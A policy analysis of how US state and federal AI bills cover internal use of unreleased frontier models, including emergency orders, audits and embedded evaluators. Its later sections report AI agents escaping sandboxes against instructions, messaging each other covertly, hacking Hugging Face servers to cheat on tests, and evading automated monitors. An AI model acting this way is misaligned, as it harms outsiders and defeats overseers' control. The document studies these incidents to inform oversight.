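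For example, the sample model's developer might promise in its framework to test its monitoring system before letting more than 100 copies of a model edit training code. An auditor could check the records to see whether and when the company ran the test. If the developer promised only that senior staff would "consider the risks", the auditor could confirm little more than that a meeting took place. The auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, and does not have to decide whether they were good enough. An audit therefore adds to companies' existing incentive to make vague promises.

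The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare the summaries the company gave the state with the full assessment. The California and New York laws give no one outside the company the right to make that comparison. Kwon and Casper had identified the lack of such checks as a gap in state oversight.

An annual audit would usually come too late to affect the sample model. If staff used the model from February to May 2028 and the auditor reported on 1 December, the company would have until 31 December to publish the findings. By then customers would have had the model for about seven months, and its successor might already be in use.

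The Illinois law provides some protection against friendly auditors. An auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models, the auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace a strict one the following year.

Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The law does not expressly let them try out the internal model or interview the researchers who use it, though they would struggle to assess a company's internal controls properly without talking to its staff.

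## Testimony, consultations and bills in Washington, 2024 to 2026

The federal government proposed requiring companies to report on unreleased models a year before California enacted such a requirement. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce published a draft rule under which companies would report every quarter on AI training runs above 10^26 operations, including runs they planned to start within six months. The rule depended on an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the department had finalized the rule. After a public consultation, the White House published an AI Action Plan in July 2025 that relied on voluntary testing instead.

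In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not allege that anyone had done so, but unlike most outside critics, he had seen the company's security himself.

In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic told the House committee on competition with China that he expected extremely powerful systems within about 18 months. That forecast helps the case for early oversight, but a member who mainly fears losing a race to China could take it as a reason to speed up AI development.

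### Three bills

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that heard Saunders, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. A year later, on 29 September, the day Newsom signed SB 53, they introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to create a federal testing programme. The bill does not mention the hearing, so the sequence shows only that its sponsors already knew of the problem.

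In the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft covered topics from frontier models to school curricula. Obernolte reused much of the part on frontier models in a narrower bill dated 22 July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

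| | Senate bill, September 2025 | House draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deploy" | Provide access outside the developer's custody | Make available to a third party, except to develop or assess the model | Make available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate the model |
| Duties before release | Join federal testing; hand over code, data and weights on request | Framework covering internal use; outside assessment twice a year | Framework; summaries every three months; yearly audit; outside assessment of the largest companies |
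| Enforcement | At least $1 million a day; no release without compliance | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | The same, plus emergency orders with fines of up to $10 million a day |
| State law | No clause | Blocks laws on model development for three years | Blocks new duties on disclosure, audits and incidents, with no end date |

### What clause (B) excludes

None of the three definitions of deployment covers use by staff. Under clause (A) of the FRONTIER Act's definition, a company deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Clause (B) excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model".

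Clause (B) covers outsiders, such as a testing organisation or a contractor who helps with training. It is not needed to exempt internal use, because employees are not third parties and clause (A) already leaves them out. Without clause (B), a company that let METR test the sample model in the second month would count as having deployed it and would immediately owe the public a transparency report, which would give the company a good reason to keep evaluators out.

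The exclusion covers only work on "such model". If the company lent the sample model to a contractor who used it to write training code for its successor, the company would probably have deployed the sample model, because the contractor would be developing a different model. The company's own staff could do the same work without it counting as deployment.

The word "primary" leaves the rule somewhat open to abuse, because a company could give a model to hundreds of business customers and call this an evaluation if it mainly wanted their feedback. The June draft had no such word, though California's law has a similar test. The FRONTIER Act also lets a company postpone its public report if it deploys a model under confidentiality agreements for security reasons, provided the Commerce Department gets the report on time.

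### Testing without a pass mark

Under the Senate bill, the duty to cooperate starts well before deployment. It applies to anyone who develops or owns a system above 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including a company that has taken steps to begin a training run. The Department of Energy could therefore request the sample model's weights during the four months the model is in-house. A company that refused for all four months would owe at least $120 million, a thousand times New York's fine for failing to register over the same period.

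A company would comply by taking part and handing over what the department requested. The department would report the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, but the company could still use or release a system that had done badly in testing. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted evidence before permanent oversight, so the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for it, based on what testing had shown about scheming, self-replication and "automated AI development capabilities", among other things. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

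The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it could make some of that evidence less useful. The definition includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope, so a coding agent that edits the wrong file would count. Thousands of such cases could make it hard to find the few in which a model had tried to disable its monitors.

### SB 53 as a federal model

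Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to go further than SB 53, which it found lacking on verification, standards, updating and emergency powers. On standards, it preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed. A few weeks after the group expressed that preference, Hochul had most of that text replaced.

The argument about updating applies especially to Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix a definition quickly, but Congress may take years even if everyone agrees on the change. The group therefore wanted an agency that could change which models and incidents the law covers. This slowness is also a reason for caution about strict rules, since Congress could take just as long to remove a bad one.

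The critique links to METR's January 2025 post on the dangers of unreleased models, so that argument had reached at least one advocacy paper about federal law. But the advocacy group's own worst case was a company that finds a serious risk in a deployed system and does nothing.

OpenAI set out its position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the date on the House draft. It proposed that Congress build on the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks, an approach it called "reverse federalism". CAISI, the federal testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

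OpenAI accepted that tests tied to release might give governments too little information. It wanted organisations certified by CAISI to assess companies periodically, starting with progress towards recursive self-improvement, "highly capable internal deployments" and internal monitoring. Developers would share with CAISI their own measurements of progress towards self-improvement. None of the three state laws requires an outsider to examine how far a company has automated its research, so OpenAI was asking for more regulation on this point than it already faced.

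Its proposal on incidents was weaker, because companies would report critical incidents "involving deployed models", whereas the state laws also cover incidents from internal use. If the sample model deceived its monitors in the second month, the developer could argue that it need not report this. OpenAI may have meant to include internal deployments, since it uses that phrase elsewhere in the blueprint. A statute would have to make clear whether they are covered, particularly after OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face the following month.

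### Duties while a model stays private

The June draft adopted much of California's approach. It required a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model "circumventing an oversight mechanism". The phrase is almost identical to one in SB 53, which is good evidence that the wording came from California, though not that the House drafters had read any of the research on internal deployment.

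The FRONTIER Act drops that item from the framework. Instead, it requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, unless the department agrees to another schedule. The June draft only told CAISI to set up a confidential channel for such reports. It did not say when companies had to use the channel, or make clear whether they had to use it at all. The July text therefore gives officials more regular information, but the public framework may contain less about internal use.

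Both House texts require a company to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. They leave out the word "extensively", which California's law uses but does not define, so a company could not skip the decision by giving a model to only a few researchers.

On standards, the FRONTIER Act addresses the criticisms of SB 53 fairly well. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so a company could no longer comply just by accurately describing a weak process. The Under Secretary would also have to review every summary.

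The bill would require every large developer to pay for a yearly audit of whether it had followed its framework. This clause closely matches the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an organisation licensed by the Under Secretary to judge, at least every six months, whether their safeguards were good enough. The bill expressly extends this assessment to internal use. The assessor would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, and would report to the government and the company at the same time.

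The sample model's developer would probably avoid the six-monthly assessments because it would not count as "very large". That category covers companies that have had more than $5 billion in revenue over the past three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At $600 million a year, the developer's three-year revenue would be $1.8 billion. If it had spent at least $1 billion, it would count as "large" and have to provide summaries and undergo an audit. Under the June draft, annual revenue above $500 million was enough to require outside assessments. Under either text, a start-up that spent billions but had no revenue would avoid the duties on large developers.

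The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds and the one for computing power, but could not lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

The assessors would have to apply a difficult test, under which safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If an assessor puts the chance that internal use causes $100 billion of damage at one in a thousand, the expected loss is $100 million. The safeguards would then be adequate if the company expects the model to do research worth $500 million. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, so a company's private gain might justify a danger to everyone else. The test would also allow more risk from a model that is better at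 automated research, the kind that most worried Apollo.

The June draft protected staff and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, and a worker who won a case would receive double back pay. Obernolte's July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no such protection, although Kwon and Casper had concluded that regulators may depend on whistleblowers to learn what happens inside a company.

### Orders to stop internal use

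The last item on the critics' list was emergency powers, which the FRONTIER Act sets out in detail. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be partial, for example by stopping the sample model from editing training code while still allowing safety staff to test it.

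The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger left no time for that, the Secretary would issue the order first. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another thirty to decide. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order on fresh findings. One provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, longer than the sample model's four months in-house. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

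A company might reasonably fear that a Secretary would use these powers to punish it or favour a rival. The bill requires the Secretary to notify Congress within three days and to show adequate evidence at the hearing. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, so a company could lose several weeks of work before a judge looked at the case. The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

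Orders would extend automatically to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output. But automated research can also involve a model writing its successor's training code. That successor would not necessarily have been trained on the model's output, so the Secretary might have to name it separately.

The department would also need to learn of the danger in time. A company would not have to announce that its staff had started using a model, and the department might not receive a summary until almost three months later. Only very large developers would need a licensed assessor, who would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. But gradual sabotage of safety research might not look imminent to anyone until it had succeeded.

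### What would happen to the state laws

The Senate bill has no clause on state law, so the California, New York and Illinois statutes would mostly stay in force. Both House texts would override at least part of them.

The June draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but would let them regulate what happens after deployment. For this purpose it defines "deploy" a second time, as making a model "available for use, copying, or combination with other software", without mentioning a third party. Under a literal reading, a company deploys a model when it gives the model to its own staff, so state rules on internal use would survive. If a court decided that the drafters still meant outsiders, the sample model's four months would count as development, and California could lose its summaries.

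Courts usually assume that a change of wording is deliberate, which favours the literal reading, but the draft's stated aim of uniform federal oversight of model development favours the other reading. Both the federal duties and the ban on state laws would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Since companies would have a year to publish their frameworks, that requirement might operate for only two years.

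The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. California seems unlikely to keep its internal-use summaries, because the bill's list of subjects includes the results of any testing for catastrophic risk, which would cover much of what a summary contains. The state could point out that the list refers to the development, training, evaluation and release of models but does not name internal use. It could also argue that its existing duties are not "new", a word the bill does not define.

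A stricter kind of state law might have better prospects. New York's original ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk seems to fall outside the list, because it was not a rule about disclosure, audits or incidents. The baseline safety standards that Newsom proposed in November may fall outside it too, though the independent testing he proposed would probably fall inside. A company would certainly argue that such state rules conflict with the federal scheme.

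The bill could leave a gap in oversight because its ban on state duties would take effect immediately, while the Under Secretary would have 180 days to create the channel for federal summaries and companies would have a year to publish frameworks. If the President signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California might have to stop enforcing its reporting duty that day, and the federal government might not receive a summary until the end of August. Once the system was running, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and sue companies that broke the law, which would preserve some state enforcement, with penalties well above California's.

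### The bills in December 2026

None of the three texts had become law by the midterm elections in November. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no further action in June 2026. The June draft was only for discussion. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would have to pass both chambers and get the President's signature.

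The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. A long, contested bill rarely passes in the last few weeks unless party leaders attach it to one that has to pass, such as a spending bill. If their bill lapses, Hawley and Blumenthal can both reintroduce it in January, because neither was up for election in 2026.

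## Incidents inside AI companies and the demand for outside assessors, July to December 2026

When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, the case for overseeing unreleased models rested mostly on laboratory experiments and arguments about incentives. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its unreleased models had got past their restrictions, one while staff were using the model and the other during company testing.

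### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a general-purpose model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced about two months earlier that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. A few staff were using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the isolated computer on which a model's code runs, but this one often kept looking for a way around them.

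In one test, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post theirs on a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the sandbox, then posted its results there. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of those entries, so an idea from an OpenAI model that outsiders couldn't use had reached a competitor's model.

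OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI did the grading itself and published no catch rate. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, including a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

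OpenAI presented the episode as support for releasing models gradually, starting with a few monitored employees. That is fair, since the monitoring let staff notice the problem and stop. But the company's tests before internal use had missed it, which limits how much protection METR's proposed early checks could give on their own.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which had reported an intrusion five days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The company was testing the hacking abilities of several models, which had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages and get onto the internet. They looked for answers to their test questions, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems to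 find them.

The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, which "primarily" drove it, according to OpenAI. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as a prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

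OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- **5 July:** after an outage, the security team opened an investigation, then repaired the affected service. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed.
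- **10 to 12 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** a security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and the next day it made the connection to Hugging Face.

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and that connection. The company had much of the information it needed, but the people making the decisions did not have it, and better tests of the model would not have fixed that.

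OpenAI attributed the behaviour mainly to cheating. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. In training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, which may have made them more likely to do it again. Stix and colleagues had described this kind of reinforcement in 2025, in a scenario where a model learns to evade oversight. They had also guessed that companies would use weaker safeguards internally, as OpenAI did in this case.

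The agents were trying to pass a test, though, which is a much narrower aim than in that scenario. OpenAI did not report that any of them had sabotaged safety research or tampered with a successor. The incident is good evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but weaker evidence that such a model would pursue a long-term plan of its own.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published a separate 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's August account. They found that the agents put more effort into evading automated checks than into avoiding people. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore relies on OpenAI's own account of May and June, when staff missed the warnings.

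### Which laws applied

OpenAI was still training and testing the research model when it broke out, so even a safety check on the first day of staff use would have come too late. Legislators' rules for "internal use" may also fail to cover this stage. Apollo's definition of internal deployment probably covers it, because only OpenAI had access to the model. The privileged-tasks definition covers models that evaluate other models, but does not clearly cover a model under evaluation.

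Nobody had been hurt, so the most likely basis for a compulsory report under California's SB 53 was the clause on models that deceive their developers to get round controls. The clause exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. It also requires that the deception "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish. If it did, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to tell the state. It told the public on 21 July.

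The law's other duties fit this case less well. No transparency report would be due, and OpenAI would have to mention the model in its confidential summaries only if it had assessed the risk and testing counts as "internal use". New York's 72-hour reporting rule was not yet in force.

The Next Web doubted that the EU AI Act's reporting duties apply to the research model, because OpenAI never put it on the market. Herbosch's view was that the incident was reportable anyway, and the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, supports this.

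Older and broader laws may reach further. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He called the hack one of 80 known incidents. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Neither report mentions a claim under SB 53.

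A court order could constrain OpenAI far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, and the state's legal theories apply whether or not a model was on sale. But the state has to win the case, and a lawsuit filed after a break-in does little to prevent the first one. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported similar but less elaborate incidents by then, which partly supports OpenAI's reply, though it is a better argument for regulating the whole industry than for excusing OpenAI.

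Some of the new proposals had the same gap as the old laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, names the Hugging Face incident but would not require reports of events during "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. In October Toh argued more generally for safeguards on internal use. His employer, the Brennan Center, works mainly on democracy and the law, so the concern had spread beyond groups that specialise in AI safety.

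### The letter and the call to slow down

Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Like Saunders in his Senate testimony, many of them had presumably seen things that outside critics could not, but the letter contained little evidence for their claims.

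The Institute for Progress (IFP) assessed the letter's argument in three parts. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are moving quickly towards fully automated AI research, citing a simple METR forecast that AI will do over 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. It considered the claim that this would be dangerous plausible but hard to measure. It thought that whether pacing is a good response depends on what "pacing" means, since the letter could support many different policies.

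IFP was mainly unsure how much faster AI would improve. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested that progress had sped up with its Mythos models, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no speed-up as of August. IFP also considered it possible that full automation would only sustain the current rate of progress. Companies might run short of data, or models might improve at mathematics, where answers are easy to check, without getting much better at messier work. METR's November estimate for Anthropic weakens the doubt about whether progress had sped up, but does not rule out later bottlenecks.

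IFP therefore recommended 23 preparatory measures that would be useful even if the danger proved small. It wanted Congress to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, at least $84 million a year. Several other measures would develop ways to verify what AI chips are being used for, including a fully verifiable data centre. These matter for pacing because a company or country that slows down will want to know whether its rivals have too. IFP also warned that, without preparation, an alarmed public might demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres. Acharya and Delaney had drawn a similar lesson from nuclear accidents.

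Dario Amodei took up the employees' theme in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step he proposed was to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what its competitors did, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

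Others opposed slowing down. Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, though his administration promoted outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without delaying it. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta's delay shows that a company can hold back a product voluntarily, but it does not address the concern about internal models, because staff can keep using a model while customers wait for it.

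Both sides could accept evaluation, which the companies could undergo without slowing anything down. At the end of September, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

### GovAI's plan for embedded assessments

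Between the pledges and the accord, GovAI published the most detailed plan for what evaluators would do inside AI companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from a weakness of most outside testing, in which evaluators send requests to a finished or nearly finished model through an interface, much as a customer would. They can learn how the model responds, but not what permissions it has inside the company, whether the monitors cover all its work, or what staff do when an alert goes off.

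An evaluator based at the company can follow up an unexpected finding by checking the logs or asking the engineer responsible. The company can also protect sensitive material better, because the material does not have to leave the premises. If something goes wrong, someone independent already knows the systems. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

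Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator may come across trade secrets or find something that exposes the company to a lawsuit, and that helping evaluators takes up employees' time. They propose vetting and supervising evaluators, and requiring them to wait before taking certain other jobs. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already accept inspectors on their premises, which suggests that such problems are manageable, though few of those businesses change as quickly as an AI company.

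The paper sets out seven design questions, with options for each.

| Question | Range of options | What the paper recommends |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Many possible systems and practices | At least monitoring, security controls and permissions, and alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All of these, with access like that of employees doing similar work |
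| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the company chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
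| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board; later, governments if all else fails |

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to cover three areas first, and these correspond closely to what went wrong in July. Evaluators would assess monitoring by checking whether staff respond properly to alerts like the one on 27 June. They would assess security controls and permissions by testing whether agents can escape their restrictions. They would assess alignment by looking for cheating and deception throughout a model's development, including habits learned in training. Evaluators with this access could plausibly have raised the alarm in June, but this is far from certain, because OpenAI's own staff saw the warning signs and did not grasp what they meant.

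If reports were quarterly, at least one would be due during the four months the sample model stays in-house, and the public could read it. California's summaries may be as frequent, but they go only to the state. The company could redact sensitive details from the quarterly reports, but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish its plan for responding to the recommendations.

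Under this plan, evaluators can inform and embarrass a company but cannot stop it from using a model. If the board ignored them, the next step would be to involve a government body, which the paper defers until the practice has matured. Bodkin and colleagues' proposed audits, in which a failure pauses internal use, would be much stricter, but a company is far more likely to let evaluators in if they cannot halt its work.

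Apollo Research, which hoped to do embedded evaluations itself, made a similar argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), adding that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a final test before release less reliable. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute specific safety claims made by the company. This would give evaluators a clear task, but if the company writes all the claims, it also decides what they look at. Apollo warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

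### How much access the companies gave

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun working with company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact information in narrow categories defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

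That last right matters, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's November study, but not all of Anthropic's evaluators have it. METR was the only one in the top tier of a three-tier system. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need approval to publish.

Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once, or about 5,000 for each of METR's six evaluators. Even with generous access, the evaluators will have to sample the agents' work or use AI to search through it. METR and Redwood used AI agents for much of their Hugging Face analysis and found them much less reliable than human researchers.

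OpenAI had set out its own approach on 22 September, listing four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included giving a company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

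Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and retest its monitors. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help debug training runs.

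| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, apart from excluded subjects | With people OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
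| Information learned in conversation | Employees may share it as with a colleague | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which makes a refusal awkward for the company. The restrictions on conversations with employees seem more serious. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A worried employee therefore could not speak to Apollo in confidence.

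Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. An employee would learn a lot there about problems that never reach a formal report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, but Anthropic had shown a month earlier that broader access was possible.

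Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for controlling which people and material the assessors could reach. It also noted that OpenAI had admitted METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought they plausibly met the looser promise in the White House accord, which was the one OpenAI cited.

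Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compared it to contract work. The work may still make models safer, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but the public should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

OpenAI presented the assessments as a complement to safety cases for frontier training, which it had called for separately. A safety case made before training would apply earlier than any duty that begins when staff use a model, so it would have suited the Hugging Face incident, where the trouble began during training runs. It would also give assessors a written argument to challenge. Without independent review, a safety case could be just a persuasive document that a company writes about its own plans.

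### What had reported by December

The embedded assessments published by early December were all short. The first was METR's three-week trial at Anthropic in March, and the Hugging Face investigation followed in August. METR and Redwood each assigned one researcher to a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, and published a summary on 22 October.

The external evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators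 were not free to reveal where any redactions were. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

The review shows that two outsiders with good access can, within three weeks, find faults a company has missed. It is weaker evidence of whether evaluators can keep up with a company for a year, or whether a company will let them publish something seriously damaging. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the best test of that so far. METR's November study of Anthropic's research speed does not yet settle the matter, because most of that work probably came before the October announcement.

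None of the four pilots that OpenAI announced in November appears to have produced a report by early December. If the teams started when OpenAI announced the pilots, Transluce would finish around the end of the year and Apollo in the middle of March 2027.
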